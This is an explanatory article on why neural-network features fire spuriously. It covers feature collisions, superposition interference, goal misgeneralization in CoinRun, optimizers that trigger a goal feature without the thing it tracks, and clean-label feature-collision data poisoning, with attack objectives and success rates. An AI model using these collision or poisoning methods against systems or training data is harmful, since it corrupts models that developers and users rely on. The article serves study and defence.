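# Feature collisions and superposition interference as causes of spurious feature activation

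## When an internal feature fires without the thing it tracks

Spurious feature activation is an error in which a quantity inside an artificial neural network rises even though the input lacks the property that normally raises it. For example, a quantity that normally rises when a photograph contains a dog may rise when there is no dog. Two mechanisms can cause such errors even in a network that learned the property correctly. In a feature collision, two clearly different inputs end up with the same internal representation. In interference, several unrelated properties each add a little to the same quantity until the total is high enough to be mistaken for a detection. Both are mostly a nuisance on ordinary inputs, but they become more troublesome when a program searches for inputs or actions that raise the quantity, because the search may find these errors before it finds real instances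 of the property.

### Activations, features and readouts

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set by training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list at a particular layer is the network's activation vector there for a given input. One can treat it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each entry.

Suppose a network receives camera footage of a vault and has learned to register whether a diamond is on the pedestal. The vault comes from a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It is a useful example because whether the diamond is there doesn't depend on what the camera shows.

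A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "diamond present". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the word surprisingly hard to define and considered three working definitions without firmly committing to any. They were more definite that networks store features mostly as directions in activation space. The familiar example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in language models. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives the vector for "queen". In the same way, a diamond on the pedestal would lengthen the activation vector along one particular direction, and a stronger feature would lengthen it more.

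The feature's readout is the projection of the activation vector onto that direction, and the feature fires when the readout passes some threshold. In a two-dimensional example, if the diamond direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the activation vector is (3, 1), the readout is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1, or 3. With a threshold of 2, the feature fires. The vector (0, 5) points in a quite different direction but also gives a readout of 3, because the readout measures only the component along the diamond direction.

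### What ties a feature to the world

A feature's referent is the thing or property in the world that the feature tracked on the training data, which here is a real diamond on the pedestal. An activation is spurious when the feature fires strongly but its referent is absent.

Nothing ties the two together except training, and training only ever checked the tie on the inputs it used. If the diamond lay on a blue cushion in every training photograph, and the guards always took cushion and diamond away together, a feature for blue cushions would have served exactly as well as one for diamonds. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about a "reporter", a part of the network that learns to answer questions about the vault. One possible reporter translates what the rest of the network has worked out about the room. Another predicts what a person watching the video would believe. On training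 cases simple enough for people to judge correctly, both give the same answers, so both have the same loss, the error score that training drives down. The data give training no ground for choosing between them. (This is an argument about what the data leave open. It does not show that training will pick the wrong reporter.)

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how well an object can be detected from its correlates alone in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that looks for the direction separating images with the object from images without it. They then collected 50 images that the probe for, say, horses had flagged wrongly, trained a second probe to pick out images like those, and tested it on finding horses, though it had never been trained on a picture of one. Averaged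 over all the objects, these second probes were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions found by the first and second probes were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 would mean identical directions. By comparison, the directions for sink and toilet, which are often found in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

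The first probe chose the second probe's images, so some information about horses may have leaked into the second. Even so, the result casts doubt on the labels researchers give to directions. It concerns the probes more than the network, since ResNet50 may well represent horses somewhere even though the direction labeled "horse" largely picks up their usual surroundings. Before concluding that a feature fired wrongly, a researcher has to ask whether the direction was the right one for that feature.

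### Right about something else

When a "diamond present" feature fires on an image of an empty pedestal, the activation alone doesn't show why. The network may have learned a correlated property, such as the cushion. It may give the image nearly the same internal representation as an image of a real diamond, which is a feature collision. Or interference from other features may have raised the readout.

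The best-studied case of a correlated property comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents, which are networks that choose actions, to play a platform game called CoinRun. They used reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that leads to reward more frequent. The agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran competently to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. In a later experiment, reported in *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that made random rightward moves and jumps got it in 55.50%. The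 trained agent therefore seems to have reached most of its coins only because they happened to be on its way to the right.

The agent's behavior in the ordinary game doesn't show whether it learned to go right or to go to the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues built levels in which it could pass through the wall. All 114 times it reached the wall, it went through and kept going. The network's second output, the critic, estimates future reward. Its estimate peaked just in front of the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. The part of the network that chose actions had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to predict reward near the wall, and neither had learned to track the coin.

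Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated it and found that an agent could find coins anywhere once its training coins had appeared throughout the rightmost 20% of the level. Mazes required more variation. Langosco and colleagues put a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of the maze and gradually enlarged the region in which it could appear, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

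The training data also aren't enough to predict which correlate an agent will follow. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, following color rather than shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents on objects of various colors and shapes, tested them on 276 pairings, and found that the agents usually followed shape over color. They also found that the preferences an agent had after a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal. Evidently the design of the network and the order of training matter as well as the examples.

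These experiments mostly use behavior to infer which property the agent learned. But if an agent contains a feature for the end wall, that feature is accurate, and its activation counts as spurious only if someone has labeled the feature "coin".

### Collisions and interference

A correctly labeled feature can still misfire because of a collision, in which two different inputs produce the same activation vector at some layer. For example, broken glass under an odd light might produce the same vector as a real diamond. Later layers receive only that vector, so they compute the same thing for both.

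Networks can represent more features than their activation vectors have dimensions, which is called superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of a classifier that scores 1,000 categories of image from a vector of 512 numbers. Only 512 directions in that space can be at right angles to one another, so some of the directions must overlap, and an active feature then shows up faintly in the readouts of others. This interference usually does no harm, because few features are active at once and, as Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, a network can learn negative offsets that push faint readouts below the threshold. But enough faint contributions at the same time will overwhelm the offset, and the feature will fire without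 the thing it tracks.

That rarely happens by chance, but someone can search for an input that causes it. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that the network makes an error although a person would still give the right answer. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It calculates which small change to every pixel would most increase the network's error, takes a step in that direction, pulls the image back if it has moved beyond an allowed distance from the original, and repeats. An input counts as an adversarial example whatever the cause of the error. A successful attack on the vault's camera image might have added a trace of blue cushion, produced a feature collision, or caused interference to add up.

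### Telling the causes apart

To test for a correlated property, researchers can vary the candidates separately, which worked in CoinRun. Here, they can photograph the cushion without the diamond and the diamond without the cushion. If the readout follows the cushion across ordinary photographs, no rare coincidence is needed to explain the misfire. It also helps to check that the system is still competent at something. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this by scoring agents on the proxy goal they seem to have learned, in levels where it differs from the true goal. The scores suggest that agents that missed the true goal could still pursue the proxy, so they had not simply broken down.

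Identifying a collision requires checking the whole activation vector. Suppose that real diamonds give vectors near (3, 1). If the empty pedestal also gives (3, 1), the two have collided, and every other readout at that layer will also match those for a real diamond. If the pedestal gives (0, 5), the readout for "diamond present" is just as high, but the rest of the vector differs from that of a real diamond, so interference is a possible cause.

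To confirm interference, one must also know which other features were active and how much their directions overlap with the diamond feature's. This is possible in small artificial networks. Gorton and Lewis studied networks that represent 100 known features in 20 dimensions, and found that normal inputs activated few features with little overlap, while attacked inputs activated many overlapping ones together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the features of a network trained on real data are usually unknown. Researchers have to estimate them, and the reliability of a diagnosis of interference depends on how accurate those estimates are.

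The categories also overlap. Stevinson and colleagues find that correlations in the data influence how a network arranges its feature directions. If the cushion's direction points partly toward the diamond's because the two always appeared together, the resulting misfire could be described as either a learned correlate or interference, and the choice probably matters little.

It can be hard to tell whether a feature has misfired because of a collision. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a moment when a well-trained CoinRun agent's coin feature fired on a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall. The agent's estimate of its chance of finishing the level rose from 95% to 98% for a single timestep, too briefly to affect what it did. This could be a collision. But the researchers suspect that the game demands little real vision and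 that small configurations of pixels are enough to solve it. In that case, the feature may have always tracked yellow curves near walls rather than coins, and it fired correctly here.

The cause of a spurious activation can also lie outside the network. If a thief tapes a good photograph of the diamond over the lens, the network receives the same image the diamond would produce, so comparing activation vectors cannot distinguish the two cases. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes checking whether the diamond appears for "the normal reason". Its small-scale example is a detector for squares in computer-drawn pictures, which fires when the drawing program places a square and occasionally when four stray lines happen to form one. Telling these cases apart would require examining the drawing program and the detector together. The proposal depends on a precise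 account of what counts as an explanation, which the researchers say they do not yet have.

### Goals that refer to features

The misfires described so far come from chance or from an attacker, but they can also arise when the system itself is meant to raise the readout. A goal feature is a feature whose activation an agent, or the process training it, is trying to raise. An optimizer is any process that searches for inputs, plans or weights that raise a score. If the score is the readout of a "diamond present" feature, the vault's owner wants the optimizer to raise it by protecting the diamond, but the optimizer could also raise it by making the feature fire when the diamond is gone.

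Optimizers differ in what they can change. PGD edits pixels directly. A planner, like the one Christiano and colleagues imagine running the vault, compares possible sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best predicted result, so it can change the image only by changing the room or the camera. Reinforcement learning uses the readout as the reward and repeatedly strengthens whatever behavior preceded a high readout. Gradient descent, the usual method for setting a network's weights, could raise the readout by altering the network that contains the feature, unless the designers freeze that part.

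Triggering a feature may be easier or harder than producing the thing it tracks. "Easier" can mean less searching to find an option or less work to carry it out, and an option may be easier in one sense but not the other. A glass replica takes little work to make, but a planner still has to think of it, whereas locking the door may be both obvious and effective.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) gives direct evidence that an agent will follow such a feature to a place where the thing it tracks is absent. The researchers studied one of the cheese-seeking agents and found 11 channels, grids of activations laid out like the maze, that were active where the cheese was. When they set one of that layer's 32,768 activations to a high value at a spot with no cheese, the agent often walked there and ignored the real cheese. This control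 was only partial, since the agent was harder to steer to some spots, and moving the real cheese steered it better than editing all 11 channels did, presumably because real cheese also engages circuits that the researchers had not found. The researchers edited the activation directly, whereas an optimizer confined to inputs or actions would first have to find a scene without cheese that produces the same activation.

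## How different inputs come to share an internal representation

A scene without cheese can produce the same activations as a scene with cheese because a network's layers discard some of the differences between their inputs. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot keep every difference, whatever its weights are. Training also does not favor keeping differences that never affected the network's score.

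### How layers lose differences

Imagine a picture with three pixels, each 0 when dark and 1 when bright, and a layer with two outputs. One output is the sum of pixels 1 and 3, and the other is the sum of pixels 2 and 3. The picture (1, 1, 0) gives the outputs (1, 1). Its negative, (0, 0, 1), gives the same outputs, although every pixel has changed. The outputs match because the two pictures differ by (1, 1, −1), which the layer turns into (1 − 1, 1 − 1), or (0, 0).

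A linear layer's null space is the set of input changes that the layer turns into zeros. Here, it consists of all multiples of (1, 1, −1), so adding any of them to a picture leaves both outputs unchanged. An evenly gray picture, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), therefore also gives (1, 1). If the direction for "diamond present" at this layer were (0.8, 0.6), the readout would be 1.4 for all three pictures.

If a linear layer has d inputs and r independent outputs, its null space has d − r dimensions. A whole network isn't linear, but it responds almost linearly to very small changes. The same subtraction therefore gives the number of independent directions in which a particular input can change slightly without affecting a layer, as Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*. Caffenet, an early image classifier, receives 154,587 numbers for each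 photograph, and its late layer FC7 has only 4,096, which leaves at least 150,491 such directions. This count covers only tiny changes, and it doesn't show whether a series of them could turn a photograph of a diamond into one of an empty pedestal without affecting the layer.

Nonlinear steps lose more information. The widely used ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero, so −2 and −40 become the same. Pooling steps often keep only the largest number from each small patch of the image.

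Much of this loss is useful. An invariance is a change in the input that leaves the representation unchanged, and a good dog classifier needs many of them because a dog is still a dog in the shade or on the other side of the picture. An invariance is harmful when it removes a difference that matters. If every sparkling object in the training photographs was a diamond, a network could score perfectly on those photographs while discarding whatever distinguishes diamonds from broken glass.

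### Exact and near collisions

Two inputs x and x′ collide exactly at a layer if f(x) = f(x′), where f(x) is the layer's activation vector for x. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call the set of all inputs that share x's activations a pre-image. An input in that set is an invariance-based adversarial example if a person would put it in a different class from x. If x is a photograph of a diamond, a photograph of broken glass with the same activations would count, but a photograph of the same diamond in dimmer light wouldn't.

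In a near collision, the two activation vectors are a small distance apart. They are close enough to cause a misfire, because when a feature's direction has length 1, the readouts of two inputs can't differ by more than the distance between their vectors. Suppose a photograph of a diamond gives a readout of 3 and the threshold is 2. Any input whose vector is less than 1 away from the photograph's will also make the feature fire, no matter what that input shows.

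What counts as a small distance depends on the layer, since some layers produce much longer vectors than others. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) divides the distance by the square root of the number of dimensions. Other researchers compare the distance with the length of the vectors, or with the distance between two unrelated inputs.

### Giving one photograph the activations of another

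Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, searched for near collisions between photographs. They took a source image, such as a car, and a guide image, such as a dog, and looked for an altered image x that would

minimize ‖f(x) − f(guide)‖² subject to ‖x − source‖∞ < δ.

The first expression is the squared distance between the activation vectors of the altered image and the guide at a chosen layer. The constraint keeps every color value of every pixel within δ of the source. The researchers usually set δ to 10 on a scale that runs to 255, so the change is hard to see. The objective doesn't use labels, and the search changes only the image, not the network's weights.

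People still saw a car, but at FC7 the altered image was on average only 12% as far from the guide as the source was. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbors among the activations of other images. In a test of 100 random pairs, Caffenet gave the altered image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's. Even with δ at 5, the search brought the distance to the guide below 80% of its original value in 99.9% of more than 20,000 pairs.

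These images differ from ordinary adversarial examples, which are usually designed only to produce a wrong label. By several statistical measures, the activations of these images resembled those of natural photographs, while those of ordinary adversarial examples did not. A monitor that flags unusual activations at that layer would probably miss these images.

The loss of dimensions can't be the whole cause. When a linear approximation around the source image replaced the network, the search never brought the distance to the guide below 80% of its original value. The near collisions therefore seem to depend on the network's nonlinear behavior as the image moves away from the source. Depth also matters, since the distance fell only to 66% at Caffenet's second convolutional layer, which outputs more values than the image contains.

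Training doesn't seem to create the problem, since an untrained network can also have it, and training on labels evidently doesn't remove it. In a version of Caffenet with random weights, chosen so that they don't stretch or squash the signal unevenly, the search also reduced the FC7 distance to 12%. With ordinary random weights, it reduced the distance to 26%.

The search sometimes failed. With some low-resolution images and handwritten digits, the researchers had to increase δ until traces of the guide became visible. The search also often failed at FC7 after they trained Caffenet further on a narrower collection of photographs. The near collisions were largely specific to one network. Other networks misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

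### What happens without a limit on the image

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) removed the limit on how much the image could change. Given two photographs, x₁ and x₂, they searched for the change to x₁ that minimized ‖R(x₁ + change) − R(x₂)‖, where R is the activation vector at the layer just before a network's final scores. The search could have turned x₁ into a copy of x₂, but in an ordinary ResNet50 the resulting image tended to look almost identical to x₁ while having nearly the same representation as x₂.

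The researchers then repeated the search on an adversarially trained ResNet50. In adversarial training, PGD alters each training image within a small radius ε, and gradient descent then changes the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. On this network, the search turned x₁ into something that resembled x₂, because matching x₂'s representation required reproducing its visible content.

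To test whether adversarial training had protected the network only against small changes, the researchers limited the total change to x₁ and gradually loosened the limit. They measured the remaining distance to x₂'s representation as a fraction of that vector's length. In the ordinary network, the image's representation came close to the target's while the image itself stayed near its starting point. The adversarially trained network didn't produce a close match until the limit was far larger than ε. The resemblance also held for targets from classes absent from the training data.

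This is good evidence that having fewer dimensions doesn't make near collisions unavoidable, because both networks have the same number. The second network may still have near collisions, because a gradient search can miss ones that exist, and training for robustness can also make a network ignore changes that matter.

### Changing the content while the scores stay fixed

The network is too sensitive, because a tiny change to the car image produced a large change in the activations. It is also too invariant, because replacing the entire dog picture with the altered car produces almost no change in the activations. Jacobsen and colleagues studied excessive invariance using a network that let them see exactly what the classifier ignores.

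Every step of this network, a "fully invertible RevNet", is reversible, so running it backward from its final vector recovers the image exactly. That vector has as many numbers as the image. For ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the first 1,000 numbers are one score per category. The classifier uses only these scores, and the researchers call the remaining numbers nuisance variables. The network's accuracy was ordinary. It misclassified 29.5% of test photographs, compared with 24.7% for ResNet50 and 30.4% for the smaller ResNet18.

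To build a collision, the researchers combined the scores from one photograph with the nuisance variables from another and ran the network backward. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. The same procedure worked on handwritten digits. A gradient search on an ordinary network, ResNet152, produced similar images with approximately equal scores, so the failure wasn't limited to reversible networks.

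They also found it in an artificial task with unlimited training data, in which the network classified points in 100 dimensions as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or radius 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, but they could still move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its predictions.

They blame cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which penalizes a network for assigning a low probability to the correct label. Their argument uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If y is the label, x the image, s the scores and n the nuisance variables, then

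I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s).

The left side is all the information the image contains about the label. On the right, the first term is the information in the scores, and the second is what the nuisance variables add once the scores are known. Cross-entropy training increases only the first term. Once the scores are sufficient to label the training images, the loss does not reward the network for including other evidence in them. If sparkle alone identifies the diamonds, their shape can remain among the nuisance variables. As a remedy, the researchers propose training a second classifier to predict the label from the nuisance variables and penalizing the network whenever that classifier succeeds.

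The explanation fits the reversible network well, since the ignored evidence can still be recovered. It fits Caffenet less well, because Caffenet had near collisions even with random weights, before training with any loss. The architecture probably makes collisions possible, and cross-entropy just fails to remove them.

### Tests with human judges

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tests whether these invariances resemble human ones. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look like the same yellow. A model metamer is an input that gives a network nearly the same activations at some layer as a natural image or sound does.

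To make a metamer, the researchers started with random noise and used gradient descent to change it until its activations at the chosen layer matched those of the original natural input. They kept the metamer only if the network assigned it to the same class as the original and the activations matched much more closely, by three different measures, than those of random pairs of natural inputs. Because the search started from noise, the metamer would resemble the original only if matching the activations required it.

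People then tried to recognize the metamers. For images, they chose among 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For sounds, they identified a spoken word from a list of 793. The researchers tested ten image networks, with 21 or 22 participants per experiment, and two speech networks, with 20. People could usually recognize metamers of early layers. Recognition fell for later layers and was close to chance at the last ones, where the sounds resembled noise and so did many of the images. The networks classified the same metamers as accurately as the natural originals.

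Networks trained without labels gave similar results. These networks learn to produce similar activations for different crops of one photograph and different activations for different photographs. The failure therefore isn't specific to training on labels, which is a problem for any explanation that relies on cross-entropy alone. The results still fit a broader explanation, that no common training method rewards a network for preserving everything people would notice.

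Adversarial training made the metamers much more recognizable, whereas training with random changes of the same size did not. People still couldn't recognize all of the late-layer metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, the more robust ones didn't reliably produce more recognizable metamers (the correlation was 0.31, which wasn't statistically significant). This is weaker support for adversarial training than the earlier experiment with ResNet50 might suggest.

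How well other networks recognized a metamer was a good predictor of how well people did, which suggests that many of these invariances are specific to a single network. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested a consequence of this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*. They optimized one image to match a photograph's activations in several networks, switching between networks every ten steps. When they used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, the late-layer metamers became recognizable. They tested this mostly on other networks, which recognized 42% of the late-layer metamers on average, compared with less than 20% in most of the team's earlier experiments. The result was weaker for transformers, a newer design that lets distant parts of the input influence one another directly. Metamers of adversarially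 trained transformers looked natural, but other networks often failed to recognize them.

Xu and colleagues found large invariances in networks that process graphs, which are data about items and the links between them. On PubMed, a collection of linked medical papers, they kept the links but replaced the papers' descriptions with new ones chosen to match the first layer's activations. In one standard network, the new descriptions had a cosine similarity of only 0.22 with the old ones, but the network made the same prediction for 99.9% of papers. Widening the hidden layer from 16 to 64 numbers consistently reduced the invariance, as expected from d − r. They did not find comparable collisions when they kept the descriptions and changed the links. The resulting graphs were almost the same as the originals, yet the predictions matched only about 80% of the time.

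### A theorem against collisions in language models

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs, so an injective network has no exact collisions. In October 2025, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the standard kind of language model is almost always injective. This result seemed to conflict with the idea that different inputs can share an internal representation.

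Their theorem concerns transformers that read text from left to right as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let s and s′ be two prompts, θ the model's weights after training, and r(s; θ) the final-layer activation vector at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next one. Then, with probability 1,

if s ≠ s′, then r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ).

The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length must be finite. The starting weights must come from a continuous random distribution, and training must consist of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. Most activation functions in modern language models meet this condition, but ReLU does not because it has a sharp corner at zero.

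A network with a single weight illustrates the proof. Suppose it outputs θ² for one prompt and 2θ for another. The outputs are equal only if θ is 0 or 2, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being either value. For a real model, the proof uses the squared distance between the two prompts' representations, r(s; θ) and r(s′; θ), as a function of all the weights. This function is analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. Finding one choice of weights that separates the two prompts rules out the first possibility. If the last tokens differ, the weights can pass on the last token. If the difference comes earlier, one part of the model can copy the first token that differs to the last position.

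After any finite number of training steps, the probability that the weights are in the exceptional set, where inputs collide exactly, is still zero. This is because a gradient descent step is an analytic function of the weights. It can stretch and bend regions of weight space, but, apart from exceptions with no volume, it can't flatten a region into a curve.

The theorem can hold despite the null space because the number of possible prompts is finite. In the three-pixel example, if every pixel must be 0 or 1, there are only eight pictures. Only one pair collides, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and only because the weights are exactly equal. If the first output gives pixel 3 a weight of 1.003 instead of 1, all eight pictures produce different outputs. If gray values are allowed, exact collisions return, because the layer still has a null space. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*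 (2026) draws the same distinction for transformers, which can be invertible on token sequences even though their components are not invertible on arbitrary inputs. Images are closer to the gray case, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem.

They also looked for collisions in six trained models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, and compared the activations of every pair, about 5 billion in all. No pair was closer than 0.000001, their threshold for a collision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. In a second test, they took the 10 prompts with the closest activations, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

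Real computers round numbers, which the theorem ignores, so the researchers repeated the test on models with weights rounded to 8 or 4 bits and again found no collisions. In three smaller models, the minimum distance at the last layer grew by a factor of 1.5 to 5.2. Given the activations at every position in one layer of GPT-2, a small model, their method also reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error.

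### Why near collisions and single readouts remain a problem

Two pictures in the three-pixel example that no longer collide may still have very similar outputs. With the new weight, (1, 1, 0) gives (1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) gives (1.003, 1), so the readouts for "diamond present" are 1.4 and 1.4024. The layer now gives each of the eight pictures a different output, but with a threshold of 1.2 the feature fires on both of these.

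The large searches don't rule out near collisions of this kind, because the researchers sampled prompts and extended the closest ones rather than optimizing pairs of prompts to bring their activations together. Sabour and colleagues found near collisions between photographs only by optimizing, and they would probably have missed them if they had just compared unaltered photographs.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that language models can have arbitrarily close near collisions. They compared a prompt with a copy that has its last token repeated once, such as a row of 1s and a row with one more 1. If the influence of position fades with distance, the two final activation vectors get closer as the prompts get longer. This is consistent with the injectivity theorem, since the distance between the vectors is positive at any particular length. But that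 distance can become too small to register in the 16-bit number formats that many models use, in which case the model must respond to both prompts in the same way.

The researchers connect this with mistakes that Gemini 1.5, a Google model, made in copying and counting. When they asked it for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the row reached about 300 digits. A hint that the answer might not be a one helped considerably, so the model still had some information about the zero.

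In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) examined rounding in Llama and Qwen models. He found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a small number appeared at 4 bits, mostly in the later layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had instead rounded the weights, which leaves the activations free to take many more values. Von Strauss also found that the hardest prompts to separate came closer together as prompts got longer. Distances between vectors grew in later layers mainly because the vectors became longer, so a large absolute distance is weaker evidence that two prompts are well separated.

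The theorem also concerns the whole activation vector, whereas a feature's readout is a single number. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the vectors with a readout of exactly 3 form a flat surface of 4,095 dimensions, and those with a readout above a threshold of 2 fill everything on one side of another such surface. Two prompts may have very different vectors that both lie on that side, so the feature fires for both, even though their readouts will usually differ at least slightly. Similarly, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to a model's next-token probabilities, but many prompts have the same most likely next token.

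Jacobsen and colleagues designed a reversible network to be injective, meaning that different inputs always produce different full vectors, yet they could still make completely different pictures produce exactly the same 1,000 scores. The full vector contains the evidence needed to tell the pictures apart, so a better detector could in principle find it. But that doesn't help an agent whose goal depends on a readout that omits this evidence.

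In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) measured how different two images can be while still activating a single unit to a similar degree. They studied 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet50, each of which responds to one category, such as cups. For each unit, they first found an image that activated it very strongly. They then searched for images that differed as much as possible from the first but kept the unit's activation close to its original value. The search needed no gradients; it proposed images with an image generator, measured the results and kept the best. The images it found were farther from the original than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other, but the unit's activation was only 34% lower on average.

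Some of these images are not spurious, because they show the right object from another angle or with a different texture, and a cup unit ought to respond to those. The researchers asked 25 people to sort images for 12 categories to find out how many remained recognizable. People recognized the images for the adversarially trained network more often than those for an ordinary ResNet50. For the ordinary network, people recognized the images less often when the search had maximized the difference in pixels than when it had maximized the difference in a late layer's activations.

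## Poisoning training data with feature collisions

An attacker can also use a near collision between images to poison training data, which means tampering with the data to change a model's behavior. Sabour and colleagues made networks misread the images they had altered. If someone instead adds an altered image to the training data, the network may later misread a different, unaltered image. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version of data poisoning based on feature collisions. Shafahi and colleagues called it a clean-label attack because a person checking the training images would agree with every label.

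### How a correctly labeled image causes an error

The attack involves three images. The target, t, is the photograph that the attacker wants the network to misread, such as a particular fish. It isn't in the training data, and the attacker doesn't alter it. The base, b, is an ordinary photograph from the class that the attacker wants the network to assign to the target, such as a dog. The poison is an altered copy of the base, namely the image x that minimizes

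‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²,

where f(x) is the activation vector at the layer just before the final scores. The feature distance on the left is small when the poison's activations match the target's, the pixel distance on the right is small when the poison still looks like the base, and β sets the balance between them. The search repeatedly takes a gradient step that reduces the feature distance and then pulls the image partway back toward the base.

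A person labels the poisoned image "dog", but its activations are close to those for a fish image. The network therefore misclassifies it at first, and training changes the weights to correct the error.

The vault example shows why this affects the target. Suppose the last layer multiplies the two activations by the weights (1, −1), adds the results, and classifies the image as a diamond if the total is positive. Diamonds have activations near (3, 1) and score about 2, while broken glass has activations near (1, 3) and scores about −2. The target, a photograph of broken glass, has activations (1.5, 2) and scores −0.5, so the network correctly rejects it. The poison, a photograph of a diamond, has been altered so that its activations are (1.5, 2.1). It scores −0.6, which is wrong for an image labeled "diamond".

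Retraining might change the weights to (1, −0.6), which raises the poison's score to 0.24. But the target now scores 0.3, so the network classifies it as a diamond too. Typical diamonds score 2.4 and typical glass scores −0.8, so the network still classifies them correctly. The decision boundary, where the score is zero, has turned by 14 degrees.

A poisoning collision corrupts what the network learns next, whereas a collision at run time does not change the network. Retraining leaves the target's activations the same but changes the direction used to read them. The error then no longer depends on an altered input, so inspecting the target for tampering would reveal nothing.

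### One poison against frozen features

Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on transfer learning, in which developers adapt a trained network to a new task. They froze every layer of InceptionV3, an image classifier, except the last, which they trained to distinguish dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each. For each of 1,099 test photographs, they made one poison image, added it to the training set and retrained the last layer.

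The attack succeeded in all 1,099 attempts, and the retrained network's median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%. Overall test accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2% on average and never by more than 0.4%. The decision boundary rotated by about 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the training data. An earlier clean-label method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

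The 100% success rate was partly due to the setup. The last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit every image, including one labeled "dog" whose features were surrounded by those of fish. The researchers note that a 100% success rate isn't generally possible in transfer learning.

Later tests found much lower success rates. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, compared several attacks under the same conditions, with a strict limit on how much each pixel could change. They tested the attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, using a frozen network trained on a different dataset. With 25 poisons among 2,500 training images, feature collision succeeded 22% of the time. The rate was 49% on Tiny ImageNet, whose images are somewhat larger. Image size may partly explain the difference,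 since Sabour and colleagues also had more trouble producing near collisions with low-resolution images.

The success of feature collision also depends on the target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, trained clean networks many times and recorded how confidently they recognized each test image over the course of training. When the features were frozen, feature collision succeeded on 28.4% of the targets the networks had recognized least confidently, but only 1.2% of those recognized most confidently. Presumably, a typical fish has many correctly labeled neighbors that keep the decision boundary from shifting.

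In these tests, creating a feature collision was easier than using it to make the network misclassify the target. Finding a collision took about 40 seconds per attack on one graphics card, but the retrained network usually still classified the target correctly.

### When every layer is trained

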